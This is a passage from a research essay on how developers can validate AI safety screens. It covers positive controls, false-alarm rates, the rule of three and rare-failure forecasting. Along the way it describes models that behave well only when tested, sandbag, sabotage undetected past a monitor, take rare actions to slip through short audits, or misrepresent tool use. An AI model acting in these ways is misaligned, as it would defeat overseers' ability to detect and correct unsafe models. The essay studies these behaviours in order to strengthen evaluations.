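Testing whether a screen catches models that conceal their failures requires controls that do the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. A model like this can show whether a screen, with or without such adjustments, catches a model that behaves well only in tests. A model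 that developed this behaviour by accident might recognise tests by other signs, and the same adjustment might not work on it.

Medical researchers dealt with spectrum bias by testing the kinds of patients doctors see in practice. Jaeschke and colleagues describe a study of a lung scan for blood clots. In it, 731 people with a suspected clot had both the scan and the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels called an angiogram. Another 150 people had no angiogram or an unclear one, and none of them developed a clinically evident clot during a year of follow-up without treatment. The strongest scan result, "high probability", appeared in 102 of the 251 people with clots (41%) and 14 of the 630 without (2%). These figures describe how the scan performs in practice, including on mild and confusing cases.

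A developer could likewise screen an unselected series of ordinary model variants, but would have no equivalent of the angiogram to establish which are unsafe. The closest match to the year of follow-up is watching how a model behaves after release, which is too late to inform the decision to release it.

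## Can a screen find failing models when failure is rare?

Failure can be rare in two ways. A developer may screen thousands of model variants of which only a few are failing models, or a failing model may misbehave in only one conversation in thousands. The formula for Z' includes neither rate, because it uses only the means and standard deviations of the controls. If the positive controls are model organisms that misbehave in 60% of rollouts, Z' will be the same however few of the screened variants are unsafe and however rarely they misbehave.

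### Few failing models among many

Suppose a developer screens 10,000 variants, 10 of which are failing models, and flags every variant that scores more than three standard deviations above the mean of the safe models. If the safe models' scores follow a bell curve, about 0.135% of the 9,990 safe models will pass this threshold, which makes 13 or 14 false alarms. Even if the screen catches all 10 failing models, fewer than half of its flags will be correct. If it catches only five, about 27% of its flags will be correct.

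The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = prevalence × sensitivity ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

| Failing models in 10,000 | False alarms | Correct flags if the screen catches all | Correct flags if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 88% | 79% |
| 10 | 13 | 43% | 27% |
| 1 | 13 | 7% | 4% |

A low share of correct flags is tolerable if checking each flag takes little work. In the second row, the developer has to examine about two dozen models instead of 10,000.

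Companies that let customers fine-tune their models are probably closest to this situation, since they may receive thousands of training jobs, few of them malicious. Their false positive rate could be much higher than 0.135%. Egler and colleagues' best auditing agent caught 56% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, screening 10,000 jobs that include 10 attacks would produce about 100 false alarms and catch five or six of the attacks. Sites that host modified copies of open-weight models could face the same problem. Training checkpoints are also numerous, but those from one training run are closely related, and a flaw that appears halfway through will often persist in the later ones, so they are more like repeated measurements of a few models than thousands of separate candidates.

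### The tail of the safe models

The number of false alarms depends on the most extreme safe models, roughly the top one in 740, while the mean and standard deviation mostly describe the rest. The table uses the earlier example, in which the safe models' failure rates averaged 4% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. It compares a bell curve with a more realistic beta distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, and therefore the same Z'. The figures are for enough rollouts that binomial noise is negligible.

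| Threshold above the safe mean | Failure rate at the threshold | False alarms among 9,990, bell curve | False alarms, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 13% | 13 | 140 |
| 4 standard deviations | 16% | 0.3 | 39 |
| 5 standard deviations | 19% | 0.003 | 10 |

With the beta distribution and a threshold of 13%, only about 7% of the flags would be correct, even if the screen caught all 10 failing models. To reduce the expected number of false alarms to one, the developer would need a threshold of about 15% under the bell curve and about 24% under the beta distribution. The higher threshold would miss any failing model with a rate between 15% and 24%.

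A small set of controls cannot show which curve is right. In a group of ten readings, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the group's mean, because an extreme reading also increases the standard deviation. So none of ten safe controls can fall beyond their own three-standard-deviation limit, whatever the true distribution. Among a hundred controls, typically one or two would fall past the 13% threshold under the beta distribution and none under the bell curve, which is too small a difference to tell the curves apart.

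The screened variants are more informative because nearly all of them are safe. For a similar reason, Inglese and colleagues used the screened compounds to set their drug-screening threshold. But the failing models are also in the upper tail, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether a long tail consists of unusual safe models or unsafe ones.

### Testing the flagged models again

Drug laboratories typically retest each hit two to four times, according to Zhang. A developer could rerun the flagged variants with more rollouts and new scenarios. If the 13 false alarms came from chance in sampling, nearly all of them would disappear on retesting. If they came from safe models that consistently score high on this test, they would be flagged again, and someone would have to read the transcripts to decide whether those models are safe.

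As in a drug screen, retesting the hits cannot recover what the first round missed, so the overall sensitivity is the first round's sensitivity multiplied by the second's. If the first round catches 5 of 10 failing models and the second confirms 90% of those, the developer finds 4.5 on average. The developer cannot tell from the final list how many failing models the first round missed.

To find the failing models that the screen missed, the developer would have to retest variants that passed. When failing models are rare, this takes many retests. With five missed models among about 9,980 unflagged variants, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 41% chance of including at least one.

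Lowering the first threshold is usually a better use of the money. Suppose the failing models score, on average, three standard deviations above the mean of the safe models, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| First threshold | Failing models caught, out of 10 | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 5.0 | 13 |
| 2 standard deviations | 8.4 | 227 |
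| 1 standard deviation | 9.8 | 1,585 |

With the middle threshold, about 236 variants go on to the second round. Giving each of them 1,000 rollouts would take about 236,000 rollouts, less than half of the 500,000 needed to run all 10,000 variants 50 times in the first round. The second round helps find failing models that score somewhat above the safe ones, but not a model that behaves perfectly in every first-round scenario.

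### Setting a threshold with decoys

A developer can also measure false alarms directly, without assuming a shape for the tail. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does this for the related problem of finding the kinds of question that one model tends to get wrong. An auditor who compares error rates for dozens of properties, such as whether the input is long, will find some large differences by chance.

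JANUS creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions. A decoy has the same number of "yes" labels as the real property, but any difference in error rate between its two groups is due to chance. JANUS uses the decoys to estimate what share of the selected patterns are false, and chooses the lowest threshold at which that estimate is no more than 10%. It then checks each selected pattern on questions that were set aside, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points. In one variant of the procedure, one of 34 patterns was selected, with a difference of 36 points. It failed the check because the difference on the set-aside questions was 5 points.

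Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the model's errors 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. For a benchmark with 41 candidate properties, JANUS with 100 decoys selected at least one false pattern in 23.0% of runs, and at least one passed the second check in 8.5% of runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once, had lower rates of 4.6% and 1.4%. In a separate experiment, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate of false reports after both checks from 8.4% to 3.7%.

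A small set of decoys has the same weakness as a small set of controls. If none of 100 decoys passes a threshold, the estimated number of false positives is zero, but the true pass rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 false positives in a screen of 10,000 models. A developer could hide harmlessly fine-tuned copies among the variants as decoys, but would need thousands of them to confirm a false positive rate near 0.1%.

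JANUS also missed most moderate effects. In simulations based on the three audits, which had 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 37 points in two of the audits, and 46 to 47 in the third, for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. JANUS confirmed no patterns on either of the two public benchmarks, which we would expect even if several moderate ones were real. These rates are for patterns within one model's errors, so they would not carry over directly to a screen of many models.

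### A model that rarely fails

A release decision usually concerns one candidate model, so prevalence here is a judgement about how likely that model is to be unsafe rather than a count. The developer also needs to know how many rollouts it would take to see a failure if the model has one.

Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 interactions. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent rollouts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 5% for 50 rollouts and 95% for 3,000.

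The same calculation gives a limit on the failure rate after a clean test. We look for the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

1. The chance of no failures in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean rollouts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 50, it is about 6%. (The 7% given earlier for 50 rollouts came from two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider.) *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who stressed that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

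Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests. The table shows the chance that a model with a given failure rate produces no failures. The first column is for a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is for one the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
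|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing suites are therefore large enough to detect failures that happen once in 100 prompts but far too small to detect those that happen once in 10,000. The rarer failures still matter in a widely used model. If it handles a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about events almost impossible to observe during testing.

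The example screen, which flags a model after 7 failures in 50 rollouts, would practically never flag a model that fails once in 1,000. To catch such a model, the developer has to define the failure narrowly and treat a single occurrence as a hit. Small errors by the judge model then matter. If the judge wrongly reports a failure in one harmless rollout per 1,000, about 95% of safe models will have at least one reported failure in 3,000 rollouts. A person can correct this by reading the three or so flagged transcripts. Missed failures are harder to correct. If the judge overlooks half of the real ones, the developer needs 6,000 rollouts instead of 3,000, and the results would not show this.

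### Counting the rollouts

The rule of three also requires independent rollouts, and test prompts often come in families of similar wording. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.10% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation and recommends modeling the clustering directly for the final figure.

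Published results often lack the numbers needed to apply even the simple rule. Kaur gives an example from the report on Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had answered each prompt five times. The report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

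*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how developers report zero or near-zero results and found different units in each case. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In a Gemini report, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on difficulty. None of these totals can serve directly as n in the rule of three. A "0%" reported without a total may be a small number of failures rounded down.

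### Random samples and deliberate searches

The rule applies only to interactions like those in the sample. A clean result on 3,000 conversations drawn at random from ordinary use puts an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, but a clean result on 3,000 prompts written for a benchmark does so only for prompts of that kind. Kaur compared the wording of two harmful-request benchmarks with that of 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks were designed to imitate attacks and may still do that well, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

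Red-teamers search for failures rather than sampling conversations at random, so they may succeed in 30% of attempts at producing a failure that ordinary users see once in a million conversations. A search that finds no failures is also hard to convert into a failure rate, because someone who sends 100 messages, choosing each one in light of the last answer, may spend all 100 on the same wrong idea. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial and requires a new operator, or a fresh start with no shared information, for each further trial.

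How strongly a clean campaign suggests that a model lacks a flaw depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against a model that has it. The developer can measure this success rate on a model organism, so positive controls are as necessary here as on an assay plate. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate. The rate must also be measured for a rare failure, because a campaign that reliably exposes an organism misbehaving in 60% of rollouts may not expose one that misbehaves only after a particular phrase.

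Importance sampling searches for failures and estimates how often they ordinarily occur. It samples from a model altered to make failures more common, then corrects for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, each occurrence counts as one-hundredth of a failure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, 10,000 times each. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. A few of these may have been mistakes by the judge that scored the answers, since one mistake in 10,000 answers is enough to count a request. For Olmo-3-7B, however, the figure was only 17.9%, so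 the judge can have wrongly marked no more than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers as harmful.

Angell and colleagues then altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and weighted the results to estimate how likely those answers were in the unaltered model. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

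They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could greatly change the estimates. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million that it would answer a question on the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question, with no attempt to trick Phi-4, the highest estimate among 25 versions was 19%. Even a very accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to similar prompts.

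Even rarer events require other methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion that small models would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word). The method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, nine steps with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of 1 in a billion.

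Older methods that search for inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as exactly zero. Another older method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The new method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the overestimating method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer who might release a dangerous model because of an underestimate has reason to prefer the overestimating method.

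### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Some researchers instead try to predict rare failures from a test that contains none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be far too small for the behaviour to appear in practice, but it still shows which prompts come closest to causing it. The method turns each probability p into a score:

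score = −ln(−ln p)

It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fits a straight line, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. Extending the line shrinks it by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, which gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴ (1 in 2,400) for the worst in 100,000.

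Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. Overall, 34% of the forecasts were too low.

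Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, using their mean and standard deviation. A three-standard-deviation threshold makes the same assumption about the scores' shape. The bell curve's forecasts were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, and were too low 72% of the time. The gap between the two methods was larger when they forecast how often a prompt would exceed a given probability. The straight line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the bell curve by 3.3 to 4.0, so its estimates of the tail were wrong by a factor of thousands.

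The straight line can also fail badly. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

They divide the error into three main parts. The first is noise in the highest test scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is curvature in the true tail, which can push the forecast either way. The third is a rare kind of prompt that appears in real use but not in the test, which always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, and no line fitted to the other prompts' scores could predict what those attacks would do. A test of 44 prompts would contain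 none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one about 94% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast. This reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, and about threefold on the toxic prompts, where the training was gentler. They acknowledge that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. To check for this in the password experiment, they sampled 8,064 longer answers from a larger model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 answers and the trained version in none.

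Angell and colleagues found that forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates were reliable for new prompts. But the test and deployment prompts were rewordings of the same 309 requests, divided at random between the two sets. If they divided individual rewordings rather than whole requests, the test included close variants of most deployment prompts and would seldom have missed the rare kinds of prompt that spoiled Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts.

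OpenAI avoids part of this problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had the candidate model write a new one. They used the share of new answers with a given kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often the model would misbehave in that way after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates later observed, on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

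The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were usually more accurate for the rates that changed most.

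The method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only at rates of at least 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, which is the upper limit that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations with no failures. For known kinds, OpenAI does not expect to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. This would not help if the failure depends on an ability that the new model's predecessors lacked, because the old conversations may never require that ability.

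## Can separation of controls certify a screen for release decisions?

Suppose a safety screen gives a new model a clean result, and the Z'-factor of the screen's controls is 0.74. The developer could take this high score as a reason to believe the result and release the model. If the score were low, the developer could throw out the run and repeat it, much as some drug laboratories already reject individual plates based on their Z'. Certifying a screen for release decisions is much harder than rejecting a bad run, because the developer needs to know how often the screen misses real failures, which Z' does not measure.

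### The case for a control criterion

Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated sessions on Claude Mythos 5.1, so running one model organism as a control for 50 rollouts would lengthen such an audit by only about 1%. The developer could also reuse the organism for later models.

Controls also expose tests that have stopped working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, apparently describes the same fault. A switched-off filter looks the same as a working filter with nothing to find, because neither produces alarms. If Anthropic had sent one plainly prohibited request a day along the same route as the contractors' messages, the first one to get through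 would have revealed the fault. A working filter might have blocked a test request sent by any other route, leaving the fault undetected.

A developer can fix the criterion before it sees the candidate's results, which makes an awkward result harder to explain away. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds. One had covered AI that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. There may be good reasons for the change, but outsiders can debate them only because the old wording was public.

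Controls also let outsiders check a developer's claims about its audit. Suppose a developer reports that its audit found no sabotage, and that the same audit caught eight of ten models trained to sabotage. An assessor can test the second claim by supplying another model trained to sabotage and seeing whether the audit catches it.

### Rejecting a faulty run

In the example screen, the unsafe control misbehaves in 60% of rollouts, so we would expect about 30 failures in 50 rollouts. The developer could decide in advance to reject any run with fewer than 20. This rule would reject about one valid run in 700 by chance. If an update made the judge model overlook half of all failures, the expected count would fall to about 15, and the rule would reject the run about 92% of the time. Z' would fall from 0.48 to about 0.09, so a minimum Z' could also catch the fault, but counting failures is simpler.

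Checking only whether the screen still flags the control would rarely reveal the faulty judge. The example screen flags a model at 7 failures, and the control would reach that number more than 99% of the time even with that judge.

A failed control shows that something is wrong with the judge, the scenarios, the simulated user or the control itself, but a pass shows only that the screen can still detect the organism used as the control.

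The Assay Guidance Manual sets a minimum Z' of 0.4 for each plate, as one check within a longer validation. An assay that has passed the full validation still needs two more days of test plates and a replicate experiment when another laboratory takes it over. Similarly, an outside assessor who borrows a developer's safety screen should rerun the controls before relying on it.

A chemist can ignore the hits on a bad plate, but an AI developer should still count serious misbehaviour in a rejected run if a person has confirmed it by reading the transcript, because the model did misbehave. The developer should also report how many runs it rejected, since each repeat gives a failing model another chance to pass.

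### The case against a pass mark

A pass mark encourages developers to raise Z' without improving the screen, for example by choosing model organisms with blatant flaws. It also rewards trying many versions of a screen. Suppose ten versions each have a true Z' of 0.4, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Each version has about a 16% chance of scoring above 0.5 by luck, so if the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will. The developer might then publish that version's score in good faith.

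Blind controls and a full count of the discarded ones would reduce these problems. They would not help with kinds of failure nobody has imagined, which matter most when a developer wants to certify a screen.

### How many controls would certification take?

To certify a screen, a developer would have to show that it rarely misses the failures of concern. If it tests n failing models and catches them all, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate:

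upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 10 controls the limit is 26%, or 31% using the two-sided interval from earlier. The table gives the number of controls needed for lower limits if the screen misses none of them and if it misses one.

| Upper limit on miss rate | Controls needed, none missed | Controls needed, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

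Even a good screen could easily fail such a test. A screen that misses 2% of failing models has only a 30% chance of catching 59 out of 59. A developer who wants a reasonable chance of showing that the miss rate is below 5% needs either a much better screen or a larger set of controls with a rule, set in advance, that allows a few misses.

These figures assume that the controls are independent draws from the failures of concern. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, show how much this assumption can matter. They built software that checks genome-editing plans and refuses dangerous ones, and it refused none of the 288 legitimate plans they tested. If those plans are independent, the upper limit on the rate of wrong refusals is 1.03%. But all 288 came from three templates, and if only the templates are independent, the limit is 63.2%.

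The same arithmetic applies to missed models. *AuditBench*, a suite of 56 organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, is large for this field. If a screen caught all 56, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 5.2% counting each model separately, but 19% counting each behaviour once. The correct limit is probably between the two. Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts gives a rough estimate of how much similarity between organisms raises the limit. With 300 organisms in 15 families of 20, and a correlation of 0.3 between results within a family, the set is equivalent to about 45 independent controls, and the limit rises from 1% to about 6.5%.

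Organisms trained to have different flaws can also be similar internally. Nadaf examined three models that other researchers had trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their misalignment lay along nearly the same internal direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. A tool that catches one of them by reading its internal activity would probably catch all three, so the second and third would add little evidence about the tool's sensitivity to other flaws.

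The three saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues made to test Anthropic's release audit were not independent controls either. All three started from the same model and trained on the same internal coding transcripts, and two learned from the same instructions to sabotage subtly. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch than the researchers intended.

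A larger or more varied set of controls would still not be a sample of the failures of concern. Suppose 80% of real failures resemble the controls, and the screen misses 1% of those and all of the others. Its overall miss rate is then about 21%. Adding controls of the same kinds could reduce the 1%, but the screen would still miss the 20% of failures that don't resemble the controls. The developer also cannot use the controls to estimate what share of real failures resemble them.

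Some kinds of control may also be hard to make. In its *Risk Report* for February 2026, Anthropic lists the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models among the reasons for what it expects of its models before testing them. If such models are hard to make on purpose, they may also be less likely to arise by accident. But the difficulty also leaves a developer with few subtle controls for testing its audit.

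### How much should a clean result change a decision?

Suppose that before the test we think a model has a 2% chance of being unsafe, and the screen wrongly flags 1% of safe models. Among 10,000 such models, we would expect 200 to be unsafe.

1. Of the 9,800 safe models, 99% pass, which is 9,702.
2. If the screen catches 90% of unsafe models, 20 of the 200 pass as well.
3. The share of unsafe models among those that pass is 20 ÷ 9,722, or 0.2%.

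If the screen catches only 20% of unsafe models, 160 of them pass, and they make up 160 ÷ 9,862, or 1.6%, of all the models that pass. This screen has hardly changed the risk, while the first cut it tenfold, yet the developer would report the same clean result for both.

| Sensitivity | Chance unsafe after a pass, starting from 2% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
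| 74% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 17% |

The 74% row uses the lowest sensitivity consistent, at 95% confidence, with catching ten controls out of ten. The starting figure is a judgement, so people who disagree about it will reach different results. They can still agree on how much a pass should change the odds that the model is unsafe, because it multiplies those odds by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false positive rate), which is about 0.1 for the first screen and 0.8 for the second.

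The false positive rate barely affects this calculation. If it were 10% instead of 1%, a pass from the screen with 90% sensitivity would still leave a risk of about 0.2%. Z' gives equal weight to the noise in the two sets of controls, but a developer interpreting a pass mainly needs to know how the screen performs on unsafe models.

The risk that remains after a pass depends on how often unsafe models misbehave. With 50 rollouts, the example screen has a Z' of 0.48 whatever that rate is. If unsafe models misbehave in 60% of rollouts, as the control does, a pass reduces a 2% risk almost to zero. If they misbehave in 20%, a pass leaves a 0.2% risk, and if they misbehave in 10%, it leaves 1.6%.

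In practice a developer doesn't know the screen's sensitivity. Suppose it considers 90% and 20% equally likely, for an average of 55%. A pass then lowers the 2% risk to 0.9%. Nearly nine-tenths of that remaining risk comes from the possibility that the sensitivity is only 20%, so the developer would gain more by measuring the screen's sensitivity than by running a good screen for longer.

A second screen helps only if it has different weaknesses. If two screens each have 90% sensitivity and their misses are independent, passing the first lowers the risk from 2% to about 0.2%, and passing the second lowers it to about 0.02%. If they miss exactly the same unsafe models, the risk stays at 0.2% after the second pass. Two evaluators who use the same testing tool, the same judge model or the same published organisms may be closer to the second case.

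### What the rules ask for

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, gives detailed guidance on testing. The Code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Companies that sign it must conduct evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as possible within the test, and external validity if they are a suitable guide to behaviour outside it. It is reproducible if repeating it with the same data, code and conditions gives consistent results.

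The Code's examples of how to show internal validity include large enough samples, measurements of statistical power, repeated runs under different conditions and close inspection of transcripts. Neither these examples nor the appendix on model evaluations mentions testing the evaluation on a model known to fail. A company could offer such a test as evidence of statistical power, but it could also calculate power from the number of rollouts alone, assuming that its scenarios would trigger the failure.

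Signatories must also minimise the risk that a test fails to draw out what a model can do, or that the model deceives the testers. They have to use state-of-the-art methods and at least match the efforts of people who might misuse the model. This requirement addresses the same danger as a positive control, but it sets a standard for testing effort. A company that ran a positive control would learn whether its effort had worked.

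The Code's "safe reference model" is something like a negative control. A new model can count as similarly safe if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and it is then exempt from independent external evaluation. A benchmark that had stopped working could give both models the same low score, and the new model would meet the benchmark condition. The other conditions offer some protection, since the company must also have no reason to foresee a materially different risk, but it would still be sensible to add a positive control to the benchmark. According to the European Commission, a taskforce of signatories chaired by its AI Office works on applying the Code coherently, and this group could recommend adding one.

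METR (2025) has written a template, based on the Code, for developers' own safety frameworks. It keeps the Code's three standards and adds safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours. Anthropic's framework, as summarised in the company's September 2026 system card, commits it to testing models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Neither summary mentions positive controls.

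A framework relies less on a test's sensitivity once the test has found the danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra states that the model reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's framework, and that OpenAI strengthened its protections accordingly. Sensitivity becomes a problem for the risks on which a developer reports little or nothing.

### What developers and assessors report

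The main alignment audit in Anthropic's system card compares Mythos 5.1 with earlier Claude models. Anthropic explains that the absolute scores depend on the choice of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for such comparisons. The audit can show, for example, that the new model behaves slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. But it does not include a dangerous model, so it cannot show what score one would get.

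A separate check looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A grader model read 500 transcripts from tests on chemical and biological weapons and 300 from tests of cyber capability, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader catches every case and the transcripts are independent, the rule of three gives upper limits of about 0.6% and 1% on the share of transcripts with sandbagging. If it catches one case in five, the limits are 3% and 5%. Anthropic does not report how the grader rated transcripts from a model known to be sandbagging, so readers can't tell which limits to use.

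Elsewhere, the system card includes positive controls of a kind. In LinuxArena, a set of tasks on real Linux machines, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a monitor model. With extended reasoning switched off, it succeeded undetected in about 22% of attempts. This figure understates how often the monitor missed sabotage, because the model often failed to complete the side task. Under similar conditions, it completed the task in about half of its attempts, so the monitor probably missed around four in ten of the completed ones. The control was demanding because Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the model stealthiest.

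Another experiment tested whether models can deliberately take an action very rarely, which would let them avoid misbehaving during a short audit. Anthropic asked models to take an action 1% of the time and collected 4,000 samples in each setting. Mythos 5.1 sometimes took the action when the prompt supplied a random string, but never when it had to find its own source of randomness. The test could therefore detect the action, and if the samples are independent, the zero counts put an upper limit of about 0.07% on how often the model acts in the settings without a supplied string.

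Developers can also report that a test is weak. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." This disclosure is more useful than a statement alone that OpenAI found no sandbagging, because it lets readers know to give a clean result little weight.

Outside assessors have used controls more clearly in research than in assessments of actual models. Jordan and Joseph describe a blind game in which one team made five models, some sandbagging and some benign, and another team tried to tell them apart. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. All four were ordinary models, three of them already released, and none had been deliberately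 built to sabotage research. Results on those four alone can't show how the method would perform on a model that does.

METR (2025) listed "model organism trial results" among the public evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. For its review of the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR also received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An assessor with this access could check a control experiment properly. Outsiders usually have only the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was rather than to evaluate the models.

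### A validation record

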